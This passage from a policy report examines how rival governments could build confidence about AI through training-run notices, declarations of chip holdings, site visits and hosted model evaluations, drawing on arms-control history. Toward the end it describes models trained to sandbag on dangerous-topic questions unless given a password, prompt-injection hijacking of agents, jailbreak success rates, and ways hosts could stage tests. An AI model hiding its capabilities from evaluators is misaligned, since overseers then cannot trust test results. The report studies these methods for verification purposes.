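| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ | 29 days | Publishes a report when it releases a model; reports serious safety incidents to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | 10²⁶ | 29 days | Reports serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours |
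| US Executive Order 14110, from 2023 | 10²⁶ | 29 days | Told the federal government about current and planned training (rescinded in January 2025) |

The two state laws cover developers based on compute, and neither requires notice before training starts. The EU rule comes closer, because developers reserve chips well ahead and usually know before they begin that a run will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. But the notice goes to the European Commission, and a Chinese or American company has to give it only if it offers the model in the EU. The rescinded American order came closest to requiring advance notice, and it would have given the US government information it could share with China.

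A threshold of 10²⁶ operations looks like a better starting point than 10²⁵ for an agreement between governments. A company with 100,000 chips could complete ten runs above 10²⁵ in a month, and announcing them all would reveal much of its experimental work. The political drawback of the higher threshold is that American companies might have to announce most of the runs, because American limits on chip sales make very large runs harder for Chinese developers.

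Notice of a training run can be shorter than notice of a troop exercise, because a model can do very little after one day of training, while an exercise may turn into an attack on its first day. Two or three weeks would let officials ask questions before the run begins. Developers often stop, restart or extend runs, so they would also have to send corrections. A second notice, shortly before the developer starts using the finished model, might matter more to a rival than the first.

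The notice could be short, giving the developer's name, the planned start date, the expected compute, the country where the chips are and an official to call. Governments could send it the way the nuclear risk reduction centres send notices of missile launches. Each government would want a copy to go straight to the analysts who watch foreign data centres, because Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch never reached Russia's radar operators.

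### What a compute threshold misses

Governments care about what a model can do, and compute is only a proxy for that. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advises lawmakers to allow for replacing the measure as well as updating the number.

Better algorithms are the most serious problem for notification thresholds based on training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that startled American investors in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is a twenty-fifth of the American threshold and less than half the European one, so neither would have produced a notice. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by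 two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would miss it. The paper proposes banning runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitoring those above 10²², with the limits phased in. That is arms control rather than confidence-building, and better algorithms would weaken those limits too.

Developers could also split a run, much as Russia split its exercises by command. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with only about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run. Twenty such sites would equal the 100,000 chips in the example, yet each would do only about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Over a year, about 8,000 chips would be enough to reach 10²⁶. The threshold therefore has to apply to all the computation used to train a model, wherever and whenever it took place.

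The total should include later stages of training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers improve it with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. A developer could stop the first stage at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and spend another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. California's law counts both stages, but a rule that counted only the first would not cover the model.

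Counts of training compute leave out *inference*, the use of a finished model. Many models do better on hard problems when they use more computation per answer, and a government with enough chips can run thousands of copies at once. Scher and Thiergart expect that international agreements may eventually have to cover inference and later training. Yearly declarations of chips would give a better idea of inference capacity than notices of individual training runs.

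Distillation leaves another gap, because it can give a small model much of a large one's ability with far less compute. Adding the large model's compute to the small model's total would close the gap, but the rule would then also cover hundreds of minor models that students and small companies make by distillation. A Chinese developer that had distilled an American model without permission would also be unlikely to tell the US government.

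### What a rival would learn

A rival would learn from notice of a training run that a large model is coming, when to expect it and roughly how much the developer is investing, but not how the model will be trained, what it is for or what it will be able to do.

The details in a notice can together reveal more than the sender intends. If a notice gives a total of 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations and a length of 90 days, a rival can divide them to get 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If the rival also knows the type of chip, it can infer that the developer is using about 100,000 of them on one project. A cautious government would therefore report the total as a broad range, such as 1 to 3 × 10²⁶, and leave out the end date.

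Advance notice of a training run would reassure a rival only modestly, because a training run seldom looks like an attack and so needs less explanation than troop movements near a border. News of a very large run could also make the rival more afraid of falling behind. Notice would help most if the rival had imagined something larger, or if regular notices over several years showed that large runs were routine and that no sudden leap in capability had followed them.

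A missing notice would also be hard to interpret. In 2022 Ukraine could count the tanks near its border and see that Russia had given no notice of them. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips draws something like 150 megawatts, enough for a foreign analyst to notice, but it may draw about as much when running a model for customers as when training one. An undeclared run is easiest to detect later, if the developer releases the model. Outside researchers can then estimate the training compute from the model's size and the amount of training data, and compare the result with the notices. Their estimates may be wrong by a factor of two or three, and they could not make them for a model that a government did not release.

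## Periodic declarations, from biological laboratories to computing power

A government notified of every training run in a rival state still would not know how many AI chips that state has or how many models it could run at once. To learn this, it would need *declarations*, which are periodic written statements about holdings, sites or programmes. States have exchanged declarations about biological laboratories, civilian plutonium and arms sales for decades. The biological exchange is the oldest of these and shows most clearly how such a system can fail.

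### What states report about biology

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. Its members agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year "to prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", and the first exchange took place in 1987. They expanded the reporting forms in 1991, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022).

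| Form | What a state reports | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories with the highest safety standards: name, location and type of work | 1986 |
| A, part 2 | Biological defence research programmes | 1991 |
| B | Outbreaks of disease that depart from the normal pattern | 1986 |
| C | How it encourages scientists to publish relevant research | 1986 |
| D | Contacts between scientists (dropped in 2011) | 1986 |
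| E | Laws and regulations | 1991 |
| F | Past offensive or defensive programmes | 1991 |
| G | Vaccine factories | 1991 |

Most of these activities are legal and look suspicious only from outside. A vaccine factory, for example, has tanks that could also be used to grow anthrax. Suppose a foreign analyst notices such a factory in a satellite image. If form G lists the factory, with its address and the diseases it makes vaccines for, the analyst has an innocent explanation to test. If the factory isn't listed, the analyst has a reason to ask questions.

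Each state files its forms by 15 April, covering the previous calendar year, and the support unit, a small UN office in Geneva, passes them to the other members. Until 2006, UN officials compiled the untranslated forms into a document that typically ran to more than 1,000 pages in six languages. The forms are now on a website, where each state decides whether the public can see its own.

### Who files and who reads

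In every year before 2021, fewer than half of the members of the Biological Weapons Convention filed declarations. *Confidence-Building Measures under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Feakes, 2023), a briefing by the head of the convention's support unit, gives the figures up to 2022, and CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) gives those for 2023 and 2024.

| Year | States that filed | Share of members |
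|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 17 | 16% |
| 1991 | 43 | 36% |
| 1996 | 52 | 38% |
| 2003 | 35 | 23% |
| 2007 | 66 | 42% |
| 2011 | 69 | 42% |
| 2016 | 83 | 48% |
| 2021 | 94 | 51% |
| 2022 | 99 | 54% |
| 2023 | 106 | about 57% |
| 2024 | 113 | about 60% |

Feakes told delegates in a briefing that 102 states had filed declarations for the 2025 round by mid-August, 14 more than at the same point in 2024 (United Nations, 2025). Thirty-five of the 189 members had never filed, down from 62 in 2020.

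The workload is part of the problem. In late 2024 the support unit polled about 60 of the national officials who prepare the forms. A third spent more than two weeks a year on them, and 42% had been doing the work for only one or two years. Some officials also have no legal power to demand information from other ministries, and governments that don't submit the forms face no penalty.

Fear of exposure is harder to document, because states that don't file have told the unit little about why. But even among the states that filed in 2025, 65% let only other members see their forms. A list of laboratories that handle dangerous germs could help a thief, and a full account of defence research could show which diseases a country is not ready for.

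Governments also have little reason to think anyone will read what they send. The support unit has no mandate to analyse the forms or judge their accuracy. Only 7% of the officials polled regularly read other countries' forms, and 59% hardly ever or never did. Intelligence agencies may read them more closely, but they don't report back to the states that filed them. Shearer, Potter and colleagues list the lack of analysis among the system's main weaknesses in *BWC confidence building measures*, along with low participation, restricted access and doubts about accuracy.

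### The Soviet Union's false declarations

Russia, counting the Soviet filings, is one of nine states that have filed a declaration every year since 1987. In the first years of the exchange, the Soviet Union was running the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of people working in military laboratories and in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. Anthrax spores had leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials were still blaming contaminated meat when the declarations began.

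The Soviet filings hid the programme's offensive work. A government can do this by giving an institute's real name and address but describing its research as defensive or medical. An analyst who compares the form with a satellite picture will find the institute where the form says it is. The best evidence against the Soviet Union came from people who had worked inside the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence.

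In early 1992 President Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had existed. In that year's filing, Russia used the new form F to admit to offensive work from 1946 until March 1992. The form let the new government correct the record, but the declarations had not made the Soviet government tell the truth. American and British officials considered Russia's account incomplete, and the US State Department still complains that Russia's filings have not shown what became of the programme.

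Democracies also leave things out of their declarations. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret projects that the United States had not listed in its filings. One had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. American officials said the work was defensive and legal, but a foreign government that discovered it independently would have had good reason to doubt that.

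### Attempts to revive the system

The members last changed the forms in 2011, and only slightly. Since then most of the effort has gone into persuading more states to file. Japan has promoted a step-by-step approach, in which a newcomer starts with whichever forms it can complete. Between 2022 and August 2025 the support unit held 55 training events for officials from 145 member states, and it opened a new website in March 2024. Filings rose during the same period. The unit credits much of the rise to the training, but warns that the gains could reverse because donations pay for most of the training.

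Making the forms more useful has been harder. Broader questions would reveal more, but CBW Events notes that they might also reduce the number of returns. At the August 2025 meeting, Switzerland wanted the support unit to summarise the filings so that members could follow trends. Iran insisted that such summaries should not draw on open sources, which would rule out the simplest way of checking a filing. Russia wanted a new form for military medical and biological work that states carry out on other countries' territory. The proposal is aimed mainly at the United States, which Russia accuses of running military laboratories in neighbouring countries.

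In August 2026 a working group provisionally agreed on its recommendations about the declarations, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The agreement holds only if the members adopt the group's whole report, which also covers verification, trade and aid. Restrictions on trade are probably the hardest of these subjects to settle. Verification returned to the agenda only in 2022, after talks on a binding protocol collapsed in 2001. The group's last session is due to open on 7 December 2026, and a review conference will follow in 2027.

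### Plutonium and conventional arms

In 1997 nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) each year how much civilian plutonium they held. The IAEA publishes their statements. In its last statement, for the end of 2016, China reported about 41 kilograms of separated plutonium, the form that can go into new fuel or bombs. It then stopped filing while building reprocessing plants and reactors that could produce far more.

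Because China had filed regularly, outsiders expected its statements and noticed when they stopped. American officials treated the silence as a warning sign because it coincided with rapid growth in China's nuclear arsenal. The silence does not prove that China is using civilian plutonium for weapons, and the statements had never covered military stocks.

An omission that looks suspicious can have an ordinary explanation, as happened with Japan's filings. In 2014 Japanese media reported that the country had left about 640 kilograms of plutonium out of its statements for two years. The plutonium was in fresh fuel that engineers had loaded into a reactor, which then stayed shut after the Fukushima disaster. Officials had considered fuel inside a reactor exempt, but critics argued that the plutonium was still unused.

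Under the UN Register of Conventional Arms, which the General Assembly set up in 1991, states report their yearly imports and exports of tanks, combat aircraft, warships and other major weapons. This makes it possible to check a buyer's figures against the seller's, which the other two exchanges do not allow. More than 120 states took part in the early 2000s, but in many later years about half as many or fewer did. China withdrew from 1998 to 2006 because the United States had listed US arms sales to Taiwan. A register of AI chips could run into the same dispute, since factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips and their export records would be one of the best checks on other countries' declarations.

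### What a declaration of computing power would contain

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose that organisations confidentially declare which large groups of AI chips they own and how they use them. They regard ownership as less sensitive than use, which suggests that declarations could start with *compute holdings*, a country's stock of AI chips and data centres. Scher and colleagues would also begin with limited declarations and add the locations and capacities of data centres later.

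*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and give regular updates on what their unreleased systems can do. India and Pakistan already exchange lists of nuclear sites each year. Barnett, like Scher and colleagues, sees disclosure partly as groundwork for verified limits on AI, but two governments could exchange the same information without planning such limits.

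The table shows what a declaration for an imaginary country might look like. It counts chips in units of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, because a simple total would treat old and new chips alike.

| Entry | Example for 31 December | What outsiders could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Chips by class | 1.0 million H100-equivalents at large sites: 700,000 in the newest class, 300,000 in older ones | Manufacturers' sales and customs records |
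| Large data centres | 30 sites above 10 megawatts, by province | Satellite images and building permits |
| Power | 1.8 gigawatts available to these sites, 70% in use | Grid connections and cooling equipment |
| Operators | Names of companies and their share of the chips | Company accounts |
| Large projects | Four models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that year | Released models and earlier notices |
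| Government projects | Between 50,000 and 100,000 of the chips; ministries in charge | Budgets and contracts, where public |
| Chips abroad | 200,000 that its companies own or rent in other countries | Host countries' declarations |

The 10-megawatt limit is based on what satellites can detect. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Listing sites by province would help a rival check the total without revealing the sites' addresses.

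A government can declare only the computing power it knows about. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes domestic rules that require companies to report large data centres, large training runs and big computing jobs for foreign customers. The American executive order of 2023, since rescinded, required companies to report large computing clusters and training runs. Without such a rule, officials preparing a declaration would have to rely on companies' goodwill, as many officials who handle biological declarations now rely on other ministries.

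### Checking a declaration of one million chips

Suppose that the imaginary country's rival tries to check the declared total of 1.0 million chips in three ways.

Sales records suggest that manufacturers delivered 1.5 million H100-equivalents over the past five years. Between 100,000 and 300,000 of these have probably broken down, gone out of use or left the country, so 1.2 to 1.4 million should remain. The 1.8-gigawatt power supply could run 1.2 to 1.5 million chips if each needs 1.2 to 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. Analysts judge from satellite images that the buildings could hold 1.1 to 1.4 million. The estimates run from 1.1 to 1.5 million, so the declared total is 100,000 to 500,000 chips lower.

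All three methods point the same way, but only the sales records count actual chips. The power and satellite estimates measure how many chips the sites could hold, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. If the sites use only 70% of their power, as the country declares, 1.26 gigawatts is enough for 840,000 to 1.05 million chips, which is consistent with the declared total. Half-empty buildings would explain the satellite estimate too.

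Those records could also fit an honest declaration. Perhaps 120,000 chips are in warehouses waiting for power, 80,000 are at sites too small to declare, and 100,000 arrived after 31 December. Adding these 300,000 chips to the declared total gives 1.3 million, the middle of the sales estimate. The gap therefore doesn't prove that the country lied, just as Japan's missing plutonium didn't prove that Japan had.

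It doesn't prove that the country was honest either. Even the smallest gap, 100,000 chips, would be enough for a secret 90-day training run of about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the outside estimates had been 0.9 to 1.3 million, the declared total would have fallen within them, but the country could still have been hiding 300,000 chips. Agreement between a declaration and a rough estimate is weak evidence of honesty, because a country that was careful about hiding chips would declare a number inside the range.

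The gap is most useful for deciding what to ask next. The rival could ask how many chips are in storage and how many are at small sites, then compare the answers with delivery dates. It could also track the gap over several years. If the declared total and the outside estimates both rise by 200,000 chips a year, the two sides are probably counting differently. If the estimates rise by 200,000 and the declared total by only 50,000, the evidence for hidden chips is much stronger. A visit to a few sites could show whether they are 30% empty.

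Real estimates have similar gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research institute Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and could not assign the remaining roughly 3.4 million to particular owners. Its catalogue of individual data centres covers only large, visible ones and accounted for 15% of all the chips. Outsiders are therefore better placed to question a national total than a list of sites.

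### Chips abroad, smuggled chips and military sites

A count by territory misses computing power that a country's companies rent abroad. Suppose an American company owns 50,000 chips in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese developer. Each of the three countries could omit the chips, claiming they belong on another's form, or all three could count them, for a total of 150,000. The imaginary country's form avoids this by listing chips at home and chips abroad separately. If every country also named the owners and main foreign customers of its large sites, readers could match the entries, much as they match buyers and sellers in the arms register. But cloud companies would resist naming their customers, and a developer can rent through a subsidiary in a third country.

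Smuggled chips are a harder problem, because nobody involved wants a record. A 2025 CNAS study estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. The Chinese government may not know the true number. If it did, and included the chips in its declared total, American officials could subtract legal sales and work out how well their export controls were working. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may also be missing from the supply-chain and financial records that outsiders would use to check a declaration. An incomplete declaration could therefore match those records and appear complete.

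Armed forces will probably want to leave their data centres out of any declaration. The plutonium statements openly exclude military stocks, so readers at least know what is missing. For AI chips, an open exclusion would be better than a total that only appears complete, but it would leave out the chips that worry a rival most. Declaring a broad range for all government chips, as in the example, would be a compromise.

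Even openly excluding military chips from a declaration may reveal more than a government wants. If manufacturers' records show 1.3 million chips in a country and it declares 1.0 million civilian ones, a rival can subtract and suspect that up to 300,000 are in military hands. A government that wants to prevent this has a reason to make its civilian figure vague too. Commercial data centres that also do military work make it harder to separate civilian chips from military ones.

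## Visits, observers and hosted tests

A government that doubts a rival's declaration may want to send people to check it. The Vienna Document gives European states a right to inspect one another's exercises, but most visits between rivals depend on an invitation, which gives the host much control over what its guests see.

### From invitation to report

The host first decides whom to invite. The specialists who can best judge a site can also learn the most secrets from it, so a host worried about secrecy prefers diplomats, who may lack the expertise to understand what they see.

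Visitors are more likely to reach sites with undeclared chips if they, rather than the host, choose where to go. Suppose three of a country's 30 large data centres hold more chips than it declared. If the host chooses the sites, visitors will probably never see those three. If the visitors choose three sites at random, they have a 28% chance of reaching at least one of them, and with five sites the chance rises to 43%.

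The two sides then settle the access rules, such as which rooms the visitors may enter, for how long, and whether they may question staff alone. They also have to agree on instruments, because the host fears that a visitor's device will record too much, and the visitor fears that the host has rigged any device it supplies. One remedy is for the visitor to bring several identical devices and let the host take one apart. Aarne and Petrie propose a similar check, in which inspectors dismantle a random sample of security chips. Someone also has to write a report, and readers will trust it more if the host cannot edit it.

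Even a well-run visit covers one place for a few days. Visitors can confirm that a site has chips by seeing them, but if they see none, they still know little about whether there are any in the building next door.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In May 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. The Soviet Union had stopped testing the previous August and wanted the United States to do the same. The scientists hoped to show that verification was no obstacle to a ban. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) puts the group's costs for the first year at $2.4 million.

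The Americans set up the first station in Kazakhstan on 9 July. They surveyed the ground with their own instruments before choosing the sites, as Berger, Brune and colleagues (1987) describe in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. For the permanent instruments, crews drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres into granite, where there is less noise from the surface. Within two weeks the scientists had a clear recording of high-frequency waves from an event 626 kilometres away.

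The local rock mattered because the two governments were arguing about the size of Soviet tests. A 1974 treaty, which both observed but had not ratified, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Hot rock deep beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves, so an explosion in Kazakhstan looks larger from a distance than an equal one in Nevada. When American scientists applied their Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska, they got 300 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, argue that Washington corrected for only about half of this effect and then accused Moscow of "likely" violations for most of the 1980s. Paine worked for the NRDC, so he was not neutral, but several official reviews also found no technical basis for the charge.

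Both host governments set conditions on visits by the other side's scientists. When the Soviet Union was about to resume testing in February 1987, it ordered the American scientists to turn off their equipment for at least three days, according to The Press' *Soviets to resume N-testing* (1987). The scientists could still study the rock, and that September they set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons to show how sensitive the stations were. The American government would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed Nevada sites only if they also watched a demonstration of its preferred method of measuring explosions.

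### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tried two methods of measuring the size of a nuclear explosion, using one explosion in Nevada in August and another at the Soviet site in September. The Soviet side preferred distant seismometers. The American method, called CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and scientists calculate the size of the explosion from how fast the cable shortens. This method requires foreigners to work right beside a nuclear device, and a one-metre error in the distance can change the result by about 50 kilotons.

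The rules were 105 pages long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. Americans could not enter the Soviet trailer camp in Nevada without an invitation, and signs beside the fenced cables warned that guards could use deadly force. Each side could search the other's baggage. In July, Soviet inspectors found soil and rock from their test site in crates that three Americans had packed, and the State Department said the three would not return. Both delegations included intelligence agents, according to the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004).

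CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the treaty limit. The Soviet seismic reading was 140 kilotons. The American government had claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so a 140-kiloton explosion could have given any reading from about 108 to 182. The high reading therefore did not prove a violation, as American officials quickly pointed out, though they had judged Soviet tests less leniently.

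A host can have mixed motives for offering a demonstration. CORRTEX, which measures the yield of a nuclear test with a buried cable, cannot detect secret tests because someone has to lay the cable beforehand. Van der Vink and Paine quote a former Pentagon official who said that some colleagues liked it for this reason, since time spent on it delayed a complete test ban.

The most lasting benefit may have been the data the two sides exchanged beforehand. Each gave the other the sizes of five past explosions and rock samples from its test site, which the other could still use after the visits to calibrate its distant instruments. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The experiment also helped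 the governments finish the rules for verifying the treaty, which the US Senate approved in 1990.

### A warhead on the Black Sea

On 5 July 1989 the Soviet navy let American scientists measure the radiation from a real warhead aboard the cruiser *Slava*, near Yalta. The sailors had removed all but one of the ship's cruise missiles. The Americans learned the night before the test that they could record for only ten minutes. Cochran (2011), who led the team, recalls in *The Black Sea Experiment* that a KGB officer stood over them to enforce the limit, but they collected about 24 minutes of data by adding "setup" and calibration periods.

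In *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) report that a detector about 70 centimetres from a warhead on a Soviet cruiser found uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential materials of a nuclear weapon. They estimate that the detector could have identified them from about four metres. Soviet helicopters carrying neutron detectors picked up the warhead from about 70 metres. Two other Soviet systems failed to detect it. One, in a truck on a ship alongside, could not distinguish the warhead from the natural radioactivity of the cruiser's steel, and the other was on shore, too far away.

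The test showed that some instruments could detect an unshielded warhead in a known location, but not that they could find a hidden one. A layer of tungsten would have blocked the gamma rays, although visitors might have noticed the extra metal.

The Black Sea experiment revealed more than the visitors had expected. In *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start* (November 1989), Cochran, one of the visitors, wrote that the data contained no design details of military significance. Scientists at an American weapons laboratory later compared the data with a library of American designs and, Cochran heard, concluded that the weapon had two stages. He considers this harmless, but Russian weapons laboratories disputed his claim that such measurements are safe. A host that lets visitors take data home has to consider what they might learn from it years later. The Soviet hosts also told Cochran that they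 used their helicopters to count warheads on American ships.

The US government had opposed the experiment. Its navy neither confirmed nor denied the presence of nuclear weapons on its ships, and it feared that Soviet inspectors would expect a visit in return.

### Peer review of biological laboratories

Since 2013 some members of the Biological Weapons Convention have invited experts from other countries to review how they carry out the treaty. The experts usually read the host's declarations and laws before visiting. In November 2015 the hosts included Luxembourg and the Netherlands, where experts visited public-health and research institutes. Participants said the reviews gave hosts detailed comments on their declarations, according to UNIDIR's *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (2024).

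In 2016, Germany hosted an exercise at a more sensitive site, a military medical laboratory for biological defence. Representatives of 20 states took part over two days and reported that the exercise reassured them the laboratory's work was for permitted purposes. *Increasing Transparency in Biodefence* (Lentzos, 2016) describes the exercise from an independent observer's perspective.

Few of the visitors had suspected Germany or Luxembourg of making biological weapons, so these visits did little to test how well peer review works between enemies. A visit to Georgia in November 2018 came closer. Russia had accused the United States of running a weapons programme at the Lugar Center, a laboratory in Tbilisi built with American money. Georgia opened it to experts from 17 countries, who found nothing to support the accusation. Russia was invited but stayed away, and kept making the accusation.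 The visit may have reassured other governments, but a rival that benefits from a suspicion has no reason to take part in a visit that could dispel it.

### Open Skies

The Treaty on Open Skies, which came into force in 2002, gave its members the right to fly over one another's territory without an invitation. More than 30 states, including the United States and Russia, agreed to let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph any part of their territory. The treaty was legally binding but did not limit forces. The host got 72 hours' notice, inspected the cameras and sent its own people on the flight. The cameras could show details about 30 centimetres across, enough to tell a tank from a lorry. Every member could obtain the pictures, which mattered most to countries without spy satellites.

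The members made more than 1,500 flights, but disputes over access gradually weakened the arrangement. Russia limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory on the Baltic, and barred them near its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. The United States restricted some Russian flights in return. In 2019 Russia refused to allow a flight over a large military exercise, the kind of activity its neighbours most wanted to see.

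The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to share images from their flights with the United States, didn't get the guarantees it wanted, and left in December 2021. The other members still fly over one another, though they have much less to fear from each other.

### What a data-centre tour shows

Governments could arrange similar visits for AI in at least four ways.

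| Visit | What the visitor learns | What the host risks | How the host could stage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tour of a data centre | Number and type of chips, power supply, cabling | Revealing its layout, security and customers | Move chips out beforehand; change the work they do that day |
| Demonstration of a safeguard | Whether it works in the cases shown | Showing how it works and how to get round it | Rehearse the cases; add filters that customers' versions lack |
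| Evaluation hosted by the developer | How one model does on the visitor's tests | Revealing its abilities and weaknesses; distillation | Supply a different model; restrict time and tools |
| Joint exercise on a model neither side values | How the other side tests, and whether results agree | Revealing its testing methods | Hold back its best methods and people |

On a tour, visitors can count the racks, read the labels on the chips and check the power supply. Large numbers of chips are hard to move. At eight chips to a server, 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers weighing about 1,600 tonnes in total, and satellite images might show the lorries carrying them. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors leave security cameras behind to check that the chips stay where they are.

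The racks look the same whatever the chips are computing, and a host can switch jobs in minutes, so it could run a harmless job during the visit and resume the real one that evening. Power use offers some clues, but Scher and Thiergart doubt it would be reliable against a government trying to disguise the work.

Visitors may learn more about a data center from its cabling. Chips in a large training run have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips answering questions in text need to send out very little. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast internal links and a very slow link to the outside, which could serve customers but could not usefully join a large training run. A host that built a site this way could show visitors physical evidence of this limit. Because the host would also give up some of the site's uses, the gesture would be more convincing than a tour.

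### Demonstrations and hosted evaluations

In the simplest demonstration of a safeguard, an engineer asks a model for help with a nerve agent and the model refuses. Visitors learn only that the model refuses that request. They would learn more by bringing their own requests, sealed until the test, but the host might then worry that they would leave with dangerous information if the safeguard failed.

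In a *hosted evaluation*, outsiders run their own tests on the developer's premises or systems, under the developer's conditions. Friendly governments already do this. In 2024, American and British government institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model before its release. When the two sides are rivals, the visitors also take a risk, because their tests reveal what they know. For example, a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon reveals which steps the testers consider difficult.

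The result of a hosted test depends heavily on the tester's access and effort. If a safeguard fails in 2% of attempts, a tester has a 2% chance of finding the fault with one attempt, 18% with ten and 87% with 100. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, reported on tests of whether hidden instructions could hijack an agent built on an Anthropic model. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, while new attacks that the institute's testers designed for the same model worked 81% of the time. A host that allowed only the existing attacks could have truthfully reported the lower figure.

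A developer can also tamper with the model. Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that they could train models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects unless the question contained a password. Visitors who didn't know the password would see a weak model. Testing the weights directly and retraining the model a little to bring out hidden abilities make this trick harder, but few developers would allow a rival to do either.

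Secure processors that run only jointly approved tests could also confirm that the model being tested is the one the developer uses, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a determined government.

A test that finds a dangerous capability is therefore more informative than one that finds none. Visitors who get a model to plan a cyberattack have shown that it can, but those who fail may have lacked time, skill or the right model. Two of the Soviet detectors similarly missed a warhead that was known to be there.

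### A joint exercise on a model neither side values

Some of these difficulties disappear with an old model whose weights are already public. Neither side has to protect it, and each can check that both have the same copy. American and Chinese testers could run the same tests separately, compare scores and investigate any differences. This is a form of the joint red teaming that Shoker and colleagues list, without the most sensitive part.

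The Nevada explosion of 1988 had a similar purpose. The Americans set it off only to compare methods of measurement, and learned that two respectable methods could give results on opposite sides of a legal limit. AI testers also need to compare their methods. American, British and Singaporean institutes tried a joint exercise in 2024 on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, but China does not belong to their network.

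Neither country would learn anything about the other's secret models from this kind of exercise, and a hostile government could join without giving up much. The exercise would still be useful because officials would learn how to read each other's test results.

### Testing a rival's model without an invitation

Governments can test a model without an invitation if its weights are public. They can download it, run it on their own machines for as long as they like, and retrain it to see what others might make it do. The developer cannot watch or stop the tests.

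In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with American models on 19 benchmarks. It found that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the American models. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

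DeepSeek had published its own tests in *Nature* two weeks earlier. It rated the safety of its R1 model as moderate, about the same as that of a 2024 OpenAI model, and much better when the company's separate filter screened the conversations. Both sets of results could be accurate, because the filter protects people who use DeepSeek's own service but is not part of the model's weights. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

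CAISI's findings might have calmed American fears of a Chinese lead, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented them as proof that "American AI dominates" and warned against relying on foreign models. When other governments restricted DeepSeek early in 2025, China's foreign ministry had already accused them of overstretching national security and politicising technology. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, responded more usefully in November 2025, when it began publishing risk tests of Chinese and American models side by side.

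Washington can test Chinese models uninvited much more effectively than Beijing can test American ones. American officials with enough chips can run the best Chinese open-weight models themselves, while the strongest American models run only on their developers' servers, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. Chinese testers who get access anyway can question the models but cannot examine their weights, and asking many questions may look like distillation. Neither government can test models that the other country's developers have not released. A hosted evaluation of unreleased American models, or of most released frontier ones, would let China run tests it cannot run on its own, and American officials would have to decide what to ask for in return.

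## Sharing safety technology and research between rivals

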